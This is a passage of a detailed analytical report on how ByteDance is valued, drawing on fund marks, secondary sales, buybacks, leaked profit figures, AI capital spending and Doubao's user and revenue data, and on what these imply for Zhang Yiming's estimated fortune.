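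The valuations from late 2024 are hard to reconcile with the $365 billion average that Bloomberg used in March 2025. If that average covered only BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and Fidelity was still at $410 billion and T. Rowe Price at $450 billion, BlackRock must have valued ByteDance at $235 billion. If the average also included the $312 billion buyback price, BlackRock's figure would be $288 billion. BlackRock may have been that pessimistic, or the other two may have lowered their valuations as the deadline for a TikTok ban approached.

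Press reports on the September 2026 estimate name the funds but don't give their valuations, and Burleigh mentions only BlackRock and Fidelity. The $558 billion average comes from working backward through Bloomberg's formula, so we can't tell from it whether the three funds' valuations matched or were $100 billion apart.

A fund manager has some reason to value ByteDance shares highly, because a higher valuation improves the fund's reported returns and can increase its fees. But a mutual fund that values them too highly overpays investors who leave, at the expense of those who stay. T. Rowe Price told Bloomberg that its valuation work is "separate and independent from investment management". Another weakness is that the funds all look at the same few private sales. If they raised their valuations in 2026 because someone had paid more for ByteDance shares, those valuations add little evidence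 beyond the sales themselves.

### Secondary sales

In a secondary sale, an existing investor sells shares to another investor and ByteDance receives no money. The two investors usually negotiate the price in private, and months can pass between sales large enough for the press to notice. In *ByteDance IPO*, Forge, an American marketplace for shares in private companies, describes trading in ByteDance as limited and lists no price for the shares.

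The best-documented sale took place on November 19, 2025. Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025) reports that the Chinese venture firm Capital Today bought a block of shares from Bank of China Group Investment, an early investor. The seller had priced the block at about $200 million, which valued ByteDance at $360 billion. Seven bidders pushed the valuation up by a third to $480 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok owner ByteDance’s valuation hits $480bn after share sale (report)*.

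With seven bidders, the price probably reflected more than one buyer's whim. But the most optimistic bidder tends to win an auction, and a person involved told Bloomberg that the bidding was so aggressive because investors rarely get the chance to buy a sizable block, The Edge Singapore reports. At the starting price, $200 million bought less than 0.06% of ByteDance. Zhang's 21% stake is almost 380 times as large, so he could hardly expect to get the same price per share that one firm would pay for a small holding.

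ByteDance's valuation rose again in February 2026, when General Atlantic began selling some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $550 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Valued at $550 Billion As Major Private Equity Investor Eyes Exit* (2026). General Atlantic had first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion. Some of its funds were nearing the end of their terms and had to return money to their investors. The firm hoped to complete the sale in March.

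Reuters was describing a planned sale at a $550 billion valuation, though later articles often cite the figure as the price of a completed one. One of its sources said that General Atlantic already valued its stake on the basis that ByteDance was worth $550 billion, and would expect to get no less. The figure was therefore the seller's own estimate, and Bloomberg included General Atlantic's valuation in its average in June.

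### Two investors on the same board

HSG, another early investor, used a much lower price. According to Wu, a Reuters reporter, HSG was raising a continuation fund in January 2026 to buy some of its ByteDance shares at a valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion. Such a fund takes over investments from an older one whose term is ending. HSG later raised $3 billion at a valuation of about $370 billion, according to Rallies' *Oracle Joins ByteDance US JV*, an automated news summary. American investors left, and the new ones included the Abu Dhabi firm Lunate and Singaporean state funds. Caproasia, a wealth-management news site, gives a valuation of $500 billion for the same fund, but the lower figure agrees with Wu's report and is more credible.

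General Atlantic valued ByteDance almost 50% higher than HSG did, a difference of $38 billion in the value of Zhang's stake. Lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because the heads of both firms, according to ION Analytics, sit on ByteDance's five-member board.

Timing explains some of the gap, since HSG's price range dates from before the TikTok settlement and General Atlantic's sale came after it. HSG also managed both the old fund that was selling and the new fund that was buying, so it didn't have to bargain with an outsider. A low price helps the new fund attract investors and makes its later returns look better, but investors who leave the old fund get less. By contrast, General Atlantic was a seller that wanted the highest price it could get.

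HSG's valuation may also have affected Zhang's rise in September. Bloomberg's formula implies an average valuation of about $491 billion in early June, when its reported list of five investors included HSG and General Atlantic. Reports in September named only the other three. If all five counted equally, and HSG valued ByteDance at $370 billion and General Atlantic valued it at $550 billion, the other three averaged $512 billion in June. Dropping HSG and General Atlantic would then have raised Bloomberg's average by $21 billion, and Zhang's fortune by nearly $4 billion, without any investor changing its valuation. If HSG's figure was $500 billion, dropping the two would have lowered the average to $468 billion, and the remaining three would have had to raise their valuations by an average of $90 billion over the summer.

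### Reports of $600 billion and more

Prices kept rising in the spring, at least in some parts of the market. Nikkei Asia reported in June on private trades that valued ByteDance at about $600 billion. *ByteDance reportable trades near $600B without an IPO* (Smalera, 2026) lists valuations of $550 billion in February and about $600 billion by April, and a few quotes near $900 billion. Smalera writes for a firm that trades private shares and benefits when people take such prices seriously.

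The $900 billion figure deserves much less weight than the $600 billion because it is only an asking price. According to Caproasia's *China TikTok Parent ByteDance on Track to Become First China Company* (2026), it came from a shareholder's proposed sale of a block of shares. If Bloomberg had used $900 billion, it would have estimated Zhang's fortune at about $170 billion, even after a 10% discount.

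In July the Hong Kong firm Primavera Capital was reportedly planning to move its ByteDance shares to a continuation fund at a price valuing the company at $600 billion, according to Caproasia's *Hong Kong $17 Billion Private Equity Firm Primavera Capital Group* (2026). Like HSG, Primavera would be on both sides of its deal, but its price was more than 60% higher than HSG's, which suggests the market price had risen since January.

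Even so, there may never have been a single market price. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and Yang reported in The Information that ByteDance was valued at around $330 billion on the secondary market, according to the data firm Caplight, although Chinese investors had just paid prices that valued it at $480 billion. They also give the best argument for the higher prices. Meta, which has similar businesses and nearly the same annual revenue, was worth $1.6 trillion, so a buyer could consider ByteDance cheap even at $600 billion.

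### Buybacks

ByteDance sets its own buyback prices. It has usually made separate offers to staff and to institutional investors, with the investors' offer coming in November.

The most recent price is $241.35 a share, which ByteDance announced to staff on October 13, 2026, according to *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. A month later, ByteDance offered to buy up to $6 billion of shares from investors at the same price. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported that offer, citing a letter to shareholders.

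The price had risen 20% from $200.41 in the previous year's round. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives earlier staff prices of $189.90 in March 2025 and $171 a year before that. Dividing ByteDance's valuation by its price per share gives about 1.64 billion shares in March 2025 and 1.66 billion in November 2026. The number of shares has hardly changed, so the buyback valuation rose because the price per share did.

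At ByteDance's own prices, Zhang's stake has grown much less than in Bloomberg's estimates. It rose 28%, from $65.5 billion in March 2025 to $84 billion in the autumn of 2026. At the averages behind those estimates, also without a discount, it rose 53% between March 2025 and September 2026.

### Why ByteDance pays less than other buyers

ByteDance has a reason to set a low price because it is the buyer, and any saving goes to the shareholders who don't sell. If ByteDance is worth $558 billion and investors sell it the full $6 billion of shares at the $400 billion valuation, they would give up about $2.4 billion of value. If Zhang kept all his shares, his stake would rise from 21% to 21.3% and would be worth about $0.5 billion more, even after the company had spent the cash.

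Employees also have few alternatives. The October offer limited how much they could sell. For one type of award, staff could sell only half of their shares when they vested, plus another 10% each year after that. Some limits depend on when ByteDance made the award, and those on performance awards are tighter from 2026 onward. People who had recently lost their jobs in reorganizations received the same price as current staff. In an earlier round, ByteDance had made former employees a separate offer, according to Yurieff in *ByteDance Increases Share Price in Latest Employee Buyback*.

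Investors are freer to look for other buyers, so it is puzzling that any would accept a $400 billion valuation when others were reportedly paying $600 billion. The size of the sales may explain it. ByteDance's $6 billion offer was more than 20 times as large as the block that Capital Today bought. An investor with billions of dollars in shares might not find enough buyers at the $600 billion valuation, and might prefer a certain sale at $400 billion. If so, the lower valuation is more relevant to Zhang, who owns far more than any private buyer could buy.

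Setting a cautious price also helps ByteDance avoid cutting the price later, as it has done before. *ByteDance Valuation Falls 26% to $223.5 Billion in New Employee Share Buyback*, by Yurieff and Efrati, describes an offer to American staff that was 26% lower than the one a year earlier. Such cuts are awkward for ByteDance because it pays employees partly in shares.

*字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributed article published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) in November 2026, argues that ByteDance deliberately kept the buyback price low to manage expectations while AI spending reduces its profits. In this view, the buyback gives shareholders an official price, as a stock market listing would, and the $550 billion to $600 billion valuations in private sales reflect scarcity and buyers' fear of missing out. This is possible, but the article quotes nobody at ByteDance on its motives, and an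 ordinary wish to pay less would also explain the price.

ByteDance has sometimes offered more for its shares than private investors were paying. When it offered staff about $181 a share, which valued the company at roughly $300 billion, private trades had lifted its valuation only to about $230 billion, according to Yurieff. In early 2025 some investors were still bidding as little as $240 billion, though few holders would sell at that price. Adding a fixed percentage to the buyback price therefore doesn't give a reliable market price. The buyback price moves more slowly than private prices, and can be too high when investors are gloomy about the company and too low when they are excited.

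### The prices side by side

The table shows the main prices in order, with the value of a 21% stake before any discount. Prices marked "planned" or "asking" come from reports of a proposed sale.

| Date | Kind of price | Valuation of ByteDance | 21% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Buyback | $268 billion | $56.3 billion |
| 2024 | Buyback, about $180 a share | $300 billion | $63 billion |
| November 2024 | Fund mark, Fidelity | Over $410 billion | Over $86.1 billion |
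| November 2024 | Fund mark, T. Rowe Price | Over $450 billion | Over $94.5 billion |
| December 2024 | Fund mark, SoftBank | Over $400 billion | Over $84 billion |
| March 2025 | Buyback, $189.90 a share | $312 billion | $65.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Buyback, $200.41 a share | Over $330 billion | Over $69.3 billion |
| November 2025 | Secondary sale, Capital Today | $480 billion | $100.8 billion |
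| January 2026 | Continuation fund, HSG (planned) | $350–370 billion | $73.5–77.7 billion |
| February 2026 | Secondary sale, General Atlantic (planned) | $550 billion | $115.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Secondary trades | About $600 billion | About $126 billion |
| June 2026 | Block sale (asking) | $900 billion | $189 billion |
| July 2026 | Continuation fund, Primavera (planned) | $600 billion | $126 billion |
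| September 2026 | Average of fund marks (estimate) | $558 billion | $117.2 billion |
| October and November 2026 | Buyback, $241.35 a share | $400 billion | $84 billion |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*.

The buyback prices also seem to explain Forbes's estimates, which fit valuations of $330 billion in July 2026 and $400 billion by mid-September, the same as in the 2025 and 2026 buybacks. ByteDance hadn't yet announced the 2026 buyback in mid-September, but ifeng notes that its $241.35 price was circulating early that month. Forbes very probably multiplies Zhang's stake by the latest buyback valuation, with no discount. If so, its $21.5 billion disagreement with Bloomberg is about whether to trust ByteDance or its investors to price the shares.

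Hurun seems to have carried its valuation over from the spring or early summer. *China's ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10* (Dou, 2026) reports that Hurun valued ByteDance at 3.3 trillion yuan on June 25, the same figure it used to calculate Zhang's wealth as of September 1. The dollar value rose from $485 billion to $495 billion only because the yuan strengthened. This makes the valuation's closeness to Bloomberg's early June figure less surprising.

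### Plans for a listing

A stock market listing would replace these estimates with a daily price, but ByteDance's board agreed in early May 2026 to postpone one, according to ChainCatcher's *ByteDance postpones IPO plans, with off-market gray market valuation approaching $1 trillion* (2026). Zhang reportedly thought the valuation could still rise, and that listing now would give too much of the gain to late investors who had taken little risk. He told staff that a listing was "not on the table", Smalera reports.

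The buyback is awkward if Zhang expects the shares to become much more valuable, as reported, because investors who sell to ByteDance at $241.35 would be giving up gains that would partly go to him. His opinion is weak evidence of the company's value, since every founder has reason to think the price will rise. ByteDance may also have other reasons to stay private. Bamboo Works, which covers Chinese companies, points out that staying private lets ByteDance avoid the disclosure required of listed companies.

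ByteDance had until December 2026 either to list or to give outside shareholders the right to sell their entire stakes back to it. In November it proposed moving that deadline to December 11, 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). The potential cost explains the proposal. If outside shareholders owned half of ByteDance and all wanted to sell at the buyback's $400 billion valuation, the company would need $200 billion, more than 30 times the $6 billion it offered in November. Zhang's fortune will probably remain hard to measure until the company lists or the deadline arrives.

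### The 300 million shares for AI staff

The same letter to shareholders described a plan to offer 300 million shares to employees in ByteDance's AI division. A price of $241.35 per share and a valuation of $400 billion imply that ByteDance has about 1.66 billion shares, so the offer equals 18% of the current number. If they were ordinary new shares, they would be worth $72 billion and would reduce Zhang's stake from 21% to 17.8%.

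But The Business Times reports that these shares track the value of ByteDance's AI business, so comparing them with the 1.66 billion shares in the whole company is misleading. Their value depends on what the AI business is worth and how many tracking shares there are. If there were 3 billion, for example, the staff would receive a tenth of the AI business, and Zhang would have 21% of the remaining nine tenths. His stake in the rest of ByteDance wouldn't change.

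The plan could eventually help show how much of Zhang's wealth comes from AI. To give staff shares that track the AI business, ByteDance has to value that business separately from Douyin and TikTok. It hasn't published such a value.

### Zhang's fortune at the buyback price

If ByteDance is worth $400 billion, Zhang's 21% stake is worth $84 billion, nearly $21 billion less than Adani had on Bloomberg's index in September. Bloomberg's 10% discount lowers the stake's value to $75.6 billion, which would also have put Zhang behind Ambani, who had $81.3 billion. He would still have been the richest person in China.

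To pass Adani after the discount, Zhang needed ByteDance to be worth more than about $554.5 billion, so General Atlantic's $550 billion valuation would have left him just short. Of the prices reported in 2026, only the funds' September average and the private prices of $600 billion and above were high enough.

There is no report that Bloomberg cut its estimate after the November offer, and it probably saw no need to. It seems to give buybacks little weight, since it raised Zhang's fortune by $12 billion in September, when the $241.35 price was already circulating. If it had averaged the $400 billion equally with three fund marks at $558 billion, the result would have been about $518 billion, which would have put Zhang at $98 billion and kept Adani first.

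## ByteDance's reported accounts and the cost of AI

ByteDance publishes no full accounts. It reports its results privately to shareholders, and the public learns them through leaks to journalists. The most detailed recent figures come from The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, published on September 15, 2026, the day Zhang took first place on Bloomberg's index. Three people with knowledge of the results said that revenue rose around 30% in the first half of 2026, while net profit fell to $20 billion as ByteDance spent more on AI. ByteDance did not comment.

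Leaked figures like these are good evidence of the size of ByteDance's business and the direction of its profit, but not of small changes, because they are rounded and come without the notes in which a listed company explains what it counts as profit. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, gives a net margin (profit as a share of revenue) of about 16.7%, which is $20 billion in profit divided by $120 billion in revenue. Unrounded figures of $19.5 billion and $122 billion would give a margin of 16.0%, while $20.5 billion and $118 billion would give 17.4%.

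### Revenue in 2025

ByteDance's revenue grew by 29% in 2025 to about $200 billion, and its net profit by 27% to $42 billion. These figures also come from The Information's sources, according to 董's article *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. They imply revenue of about $155 billion and profit of about $33 billion in 2024. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest* (Zhang, 2026) that revenue "grew about $200 billion". The newspaper must have meant the total, because growth of $200 billion at a rate of 29% would have taken revenue to nearly $900 billion.

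Overseas revenue grew by nearly 50% and domestic revenue by about 20%, according to Yang in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, an April 2026 report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Overseas revenue was 25% of the total in 2024, so these rates imply overall growth of about 27.5%, close to The Information's 29%. The figures are consistent, though the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

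ByteDance added roughly $20 billion of revenue abroad and $25 billion in China, where it still earned about 70% of its revenue.

### Three figures for one year's profit

Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit differ much more. They include $42 billion from The Information, roughly $50 billion from Bloomberg, and a fall of more than 70%, which would leave less than $10 billion if 2024 profit was $33 billion.

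The 70% fall in annual profit was reported first, in April 2026. Jiemian's source blamed heavy spending on AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure in the second half of 2025. Lv (2026) reported in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* that a source gave the news outlet Yicai much the same account.

Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, then responded in a post. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, he said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and reflected changes in the cost of preferred stock and options as well as new investment. He said profit had grown excluding the stock and option costs. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that he called those costs the main reason for the fall.

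Preferred stock can lower profit in this way if investors can sell it back to the company. IFRS generally treats such shares as debt. If the company records that debt at its current value, a rise in the share price increases the debt and produces a loss, although no cash leaves the company. ByteDance's outside shareholders had the right to sell their shares back from December 2026 if it didn't list, so the company may well have had to follow this rule.

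If those shareholders held half of ByteDance in preferred stock, a $64 billion rise in the company's valuation would take $32 billion off its profit, enough to cut it from $42 billion to $10 billion. The valuation could easily have risen that much in 2025. Investors' valuations averaged $365 billion in March, and the price Capital Today paid in November implied $480 billion. If so, the rising valuation that made Zhang richer also caused most of the fall in ByteDance's IFRS profit, and headlines that blamed AI for the whole fall were wrong. Li had an obvious interest in defending his employer, but The Information's later figure of 27% growth supports him.

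The gap between $42 billion and $50 billion is harder to explain. The higher figure appears in the Bloomberg article that Free Malaysia Today carried in June 2026, which calls it "profit", not "net profit". It may be pre-tax profit, since a 16% tax would reduce $50 billion to $42 billion, and that rate is close to the 15% China charges approved high-technology companies. It may also be a forecast made before ByteDance had counted its year-end spending. Investors in February 2026 were hoping for an annual profit of $48 billion, according to the contributed article in 钛媒体 on the November buyback.

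The $42 billion figure is better for comparisons with 2026, because The Information reported the figures for both years and presumably used the same measure for each. At that profit, a valuation of $500 billion is about 12 times ByteDance's annual earnings, compared with ten times using Bloomberg's figure.

### The first half of 2026

The Information's sources said that profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026. Profit in the first half of 2025 was therefore between about $20.2 billion and $22 billion. Subtracting that range from the 2025 total gives an estimate for the second half of that year.

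| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not reported | Not reported | 26% |
| 2024 | $155 billion (estimate) | $33 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2025 | $200 billion | $42 billion | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | $92 billion (estimate) | $20–22 billion (estimate) | 22–24% (estimate) |
| Second half of 2025 | $108 billion (estimate) | $20–22 billion (estimate) | 19–20% (estimate) |
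| First half of 2026 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 17% |

The estimates suggest that ByteDance's margin was already falling in the second half of 2025, when, according to Jiemian's source, AI spending jumped. The full-year margin of 21% doesn't show the decline because it includes the first half, when the margin was higher.

At the previous year's margin, ByteDance would have made a profit of $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did. The Information attributes the shortfall to AI, and the timing is consistent with that, but AI may not account for all of it. The Standard attributes the lower operating margin in late 2025 partly to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business. ByteDance's margin had also dropped by five percentage points between 2023 and 2024, when its AI spending was probably much smaller.

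### Advertising and e-commerce

Douyin is still ByteDance's largest source of revenue, and TikTok brings in nearly all of its revenue from abroad. Both sell advertising and take a share of merchants' sales on the apps. None of the reports divides ByteDance's total revenue between advertising and e-commerce.

TikTok Shop, the shopping service inside TikTok, is the best documented part of the e-commerce business. Its sales grew by nearly 70% in 2025 and were the main reason ByteDance's overseas share rose, according to TechNode (2026). 凤凰网科技 puts its 2025 sales at nearly $100 billion, from 400 million active buyers, and cites an estimate by the research firm EchoTik that TikTok Shop was almost as large as eBay in the third quarter.

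But most of that money belongs to the merchants. If ByteDance kept 10% of it (an illustrative rate), TikTok Shop would have earned the company about $10 billion, or 5% of its revenue.

TikTok Shop's sales figures for 2026 don't fit those for 2025. According to 钛媒体, it sold $50.3 billion of goods in the first half of 2026, 92% more than a year earlier, and was heading for its first year above $100 billion. That growth rate implies sales of about $26 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach the 2025 total of nearly $100 billion, TikTok Shop would have had to sell almost $74 billion in the second half of that year, and sales would then have fallen by a third in the first half of 2026. More likely, the two totals come from different estimates or cover different countries, though TikTok Shop is growing fast on either set of figures.

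The same article puts TikTok's US advertising revenue at $11.8 billion in 2025 and forecasts $13.4 billion for 2026. It gives the growth rate as 27.9%, but those figures imply 13.6%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. If the 2025 figure is roughly right, American advertising brought in about 6% of ByteDance's revenue. Bloomberg's old 25% discount for the threat of a US ban looks large by comparison, even after allowing for TikTok Shop's American business. Sales there came to $11.8 billion in the first half of 2026, including the merchants' share.

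None of these reports gives AI's share of ByteDance's revenue. The leaked results don't list revenue from Doubao subscriptions or Volcano Engine separately, and any advertising revenue that better AI brings in would appear under Douyin or TikTok. AI's effect on ByteDance's costs is easier to see.

### The AI bill

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that ByteDance's management was considering capital expenditure of $70 billion for the year and $100 billion for 2027. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, in this case mostly chips and data centers for AI. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现, reports that the 2027 figure would be four times what ByteDance spent in 2025. That implies spending of about $25 billion in 2025, which would nearly triple in 2026. ByteDance may end up spending less than planned in either year.

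ByteDance is trying to buy advanced chips and is also designing its own for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) adds that ByteDance hopes Seedance's popularity will bring more revenue to its AI and cloud businesses.

Bloomberg expected much of the money to come from the previous year's profit, but that profit, $42 billion, would cover only three fifths of the 2026 plan. In June, ByteDance asked banks for a further $20 billion, to be repaid after three years with an option to extend to five (Bloomberg, *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan*, 2026). *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that banks offered more than $30 billion and ByteDance took $29.6 billion. The profit and the loan add up to $71.6 billion, almost exactly the upper limit of the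 plan. But ByteDance hasn't said how it will use the loan, and it also needs up to $6 billion for the November buyback.

The loan itself shouldn't change Zhang's net worth, because ByteDance receives as much cash as it owes. Its effect depends on whether the chips and data centers ByteDance buys earn more than they cost.

ByteDance has yet to deduct most of its AI costs from its profit. Companies spread the cost of a data center over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. If ByteDance spreads everything over five years, the $25 billion it spent in 2025 lowers its profit by $5 billion a year. Spending $70 billion in 2026 would lower it by another $14 billion a year, and spending $100 billion in 2027 by a further $20 billion a year.

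By 2028, depreciation on those three years of spending would come to $39 billion a year, nearly as much as ByteDance's 2025 profit. This estimate is high because it assumes that ByteDance spends the full amounts and that everything it buys lasts only five years, though buildings last longer. Profit could still rise if revenue keeps growing by $45 billion or more a year, but the costs that reduced profit in the first half of 2026 will probably keep growing.

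### Catching up by 2029 or 2030

Zhang expects the spending to take years to produce better models. According to reports in November 2026, he said ByteDance might not match the leading American AI companies until 2029 or 2030. The reports came from people who heard or knew of the statement, not from ByteDance.

Bloomberg was the first to report Zhang's remarks to a meeting of all ByteDance's AI staff, on November 11. He said the company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI but would need until at least 2029 or 2030 to reach their level, according to *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (IT之家, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's story. A day later, the Chinese newspaper The Paper reported the same thing, citing several informed people who had spoken to its own reporter. Its article, *张一鸣谈字节AI* (范, 2026), quotes Zhang as saying that ByteDance would catch up in 2029 or 2030 "at the earliest".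 The attribution to Zhang is fairly secure because both newsrooms cite their own sources.

Both accounts report Zhang's concern that ByteDance trains its Seed language models on too little data, but they differ on how little, which affects the cost. In IT之家's version, ByteDance's datasets are several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading American companies, which would mean at least a hundred times smaller. The Paper says only that they are smaller. The Paper's version is easier to believe, since a model trained on a hundredth of its rivals' data would probably be much more than three or four years behind.

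ByteDance has also ruled out a cheaper way to catch up. In July, Zhang told staff that the company would not use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, even if it fell behind Chinese rivals for a time. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of the Seed team, publicly confirmed and defended that choice on December 3. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu said that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but that a team relying on it would not learn how to build one itself. He also acknowledged a clear gap between ByteDance and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

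Zhang expects ByteDance to spend heavily for at least three more years before its language models catch up in quality, and advertising and e-commerce will have to pay for most of that. The company can make money from AI before its models are the best, and Seedance already competes with the world's leading video generators.

### Falling profit and a rising valuation

The funds raised their valuations of ByteDance while AI costs were reducing its profit. The table compares the increase in their average valuation with ByteDance's results for the latest full year at each date, which was 2024 for the first date and the twelve months to June 2026 for the second.

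| | March 2025 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $365 billion | $558 billion (estimate) | 53% |
| Revenue over twelve months | $155 billion (estimate) | $228 billion (estimate) | 47% |
| Net profit over twelve months | $33 billion (estimate) | $41 billion (estimate) | 24% |

Investors valued ByteDance at 11 times its annual profit in March 2025 and at nearly 14 times in September 2026. At the earlier ratio, the company would have been worth about $450 billion in September 2026, and Zhang would have had about $85 billion after Bloomberg's 10% discount. The other $20 billion of his fortune came from investors paying more for each dollar of profit. Some may have expected AI to earn a great deal later, and others may have been responding to the TikTok settlement.

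The valuation grew almost in line with revenue, so another possible explanation is that investors regarded the lower margin as temporary, because ByteDance could cut its AI spending and return to its earlier profitability. At the same multiple of revenue as in March 2025, the company would be worth about $536 billion, or $101 billion for Zhang. An investor could have reached that figure from the growth of Douyin and TikTok, without expecting any profit from Doubao or Seedance.

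## ByteDance's AI products, their users and their revenue

ByteDance's large-model business, which sells generative AI to companies and consumers, was bringing in about $4 billion a year, according to an internal figure that reached the press on July 30, 2026. The company reorganized its AI teams that day, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that the South China Morning Post had seen the internal memo on the reorganization. ByteDance's leaked accounts don't show what it earns from AI.

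The $4 billion is an annualized rate that ByteDance calculated from average consumption in July, according to *字节跳动To B战略升级* (杨, 2026). Customers therefore used about $333 million of AI that month. ByteDance's actual AI revenue over the previous twelve months was probably much lower, because most of the business had developed since the start of 2026.

Business customers seem to account for most of the revenue, about nine tenths according to an estimate in 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026). ByteDance has not published this split, and the article's estimate is pieced together from other reports.

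### Doubao and its users

Doubao is an AI assistant similar to ChatGPT. It answers questions, searches the web, drafts text, makes pictures and holds voice and video conversations. A large language model generates each reply one token (a few characters of text) at a time. Every reply uses some computing power, so Doubao costs ByteDance more to run as people use it more.

Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to the latest count by QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). The next two assistants were Alibaba's Qwen, with 158 million, and DeepSeek, with 123 million.

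| Month in 2026 | Doubao's monthly users | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| May | 330 million | Aicpb |
| May | 368 million | QuestMobile |
| June | 382 million | QuestMobile |
| September | 419 million | QuestMobile |

The two counts of Doubao's users for May differ by 38 million. Aicpb, a site that ranks AI products, has a lower figure than QuestMobile for Doubao but a much higher one for Qwen, so neither firm consistently counts higher. Changes within one firm's figures are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two firms. QuestMobile's May figure for Doubao was 182% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 130 million users in May 2025.

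A monthly user may have opened the app only once. The Chinese news outlet LatePost reported that more than 200 million people used Doubao each day, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). That is about half the monthly figure, so a large part of Doubao's audience uses it daily.

However, the average user opened Doubao only 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or about four and a half minutes a day. The number of opens per user had fallen by 6.1% since June and the time spent by 7.8%, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Over the same three months, Doubao added 37 million users, an increase of 9.7%. Together, the changes in users and time per user imply that the total time people spent in the app rose by only about 1%.

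Doubao still dominates its market by time spent. QuestMobile counted 546 million AI app users in September, who used the apps for an average of 173.5 minutes each. Doubao's users spent about 56 billion minutes in the app, nearly three fifths of all the time spent in AI apps.

### Doubao's paid plans

Doubao was free until 2026, and its everyday functions still are. In early May, ByteDance listed three subscription tiers on Doubao's page in Apple's App Store. Prices ranged from 68 yuan (about $10) a month or 688 yuan a year to 500 yuan a month or 5,088 yuan a year, according to 中财网's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026).

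ByteDance launched the paid version, Doubao Pro, in June, using its new Doubao 2.1 models. Subscribers pay for longer and harder jobs, such as developing software, analyzing data, automating office routines and doing financial or scientific research. Anyone can try these services free up to a limit, as 第一财经 reported in *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026). The extra charge makes sense because a model generates far more tokens when it works on a program for an hour than when it answers a question.

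Aicpb found that Doubao lost 6.1 million monthly users (1.8%) in May, its first fall since it became a mass product. Aicpb's founder, Li Bangzhu, called this worrying and suggested that ByteDance had started charging too early. But in May ByteDance had only listed prices, and it planned to keep the ordinary assistant free. QuestMobile's counts of Doubao's users rose in June and again by September, so if the prices drove people away, the effect was small and brief. The South China Morning Post, which reported the loss, belongs to Alibaba, whose Qwen assistant competes with Doubao.

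There are no published subscriber numbers for Doubao. If 1% of its September users paid 68 yuan a month, it would have 4.2 million subscribers and bring in 3.4 billion yuan a year, or about $0.5 billion. That would be a lot for a Chinese consumer app that people are used to getting free, but only about 0.25% of ByteDance's revenue.

### What Doubao earns

Before the subscriptions, Doubao earned very little. In the first half of 2026 the app took in less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, mainly in shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). The commissions come from Douyin's online mall, which people can reach from inside Doubao. The figure was leaked, but it is consistent with a free app that has almost no advertising.

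At that rate, Doubao earned less than 2 yuan a year per daily user. One subscriber on the cheapest monthly plan pays 816 yuan a year, about as much as 450 free users bring in. ByteDance can therefore afford to lose some free users to gain a few paying ones, especially since free users also cost it money.

Estimates of that cost vary with what they include. LatePost put Doubao's computing bill at tens of millions of yuan a day. The data firm Xsignal estimated the cost of running the model at about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million yuan a day, which is consistent with LatePost's figure. Doubao's income would cover less than 5% of that. The brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated 132 million to 240 million yuan a day for ByteDance's combined costs, including Doubao's free service.

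### Seedance

Seedance generates video with sound. A user describes a scene in words and can add pictures, clips or recordings for the model to follow, for example to keep an actor's face the same from shot to shot. Like most video generators, Seedance starts from random noise and refines it step by step until the frames match the description.

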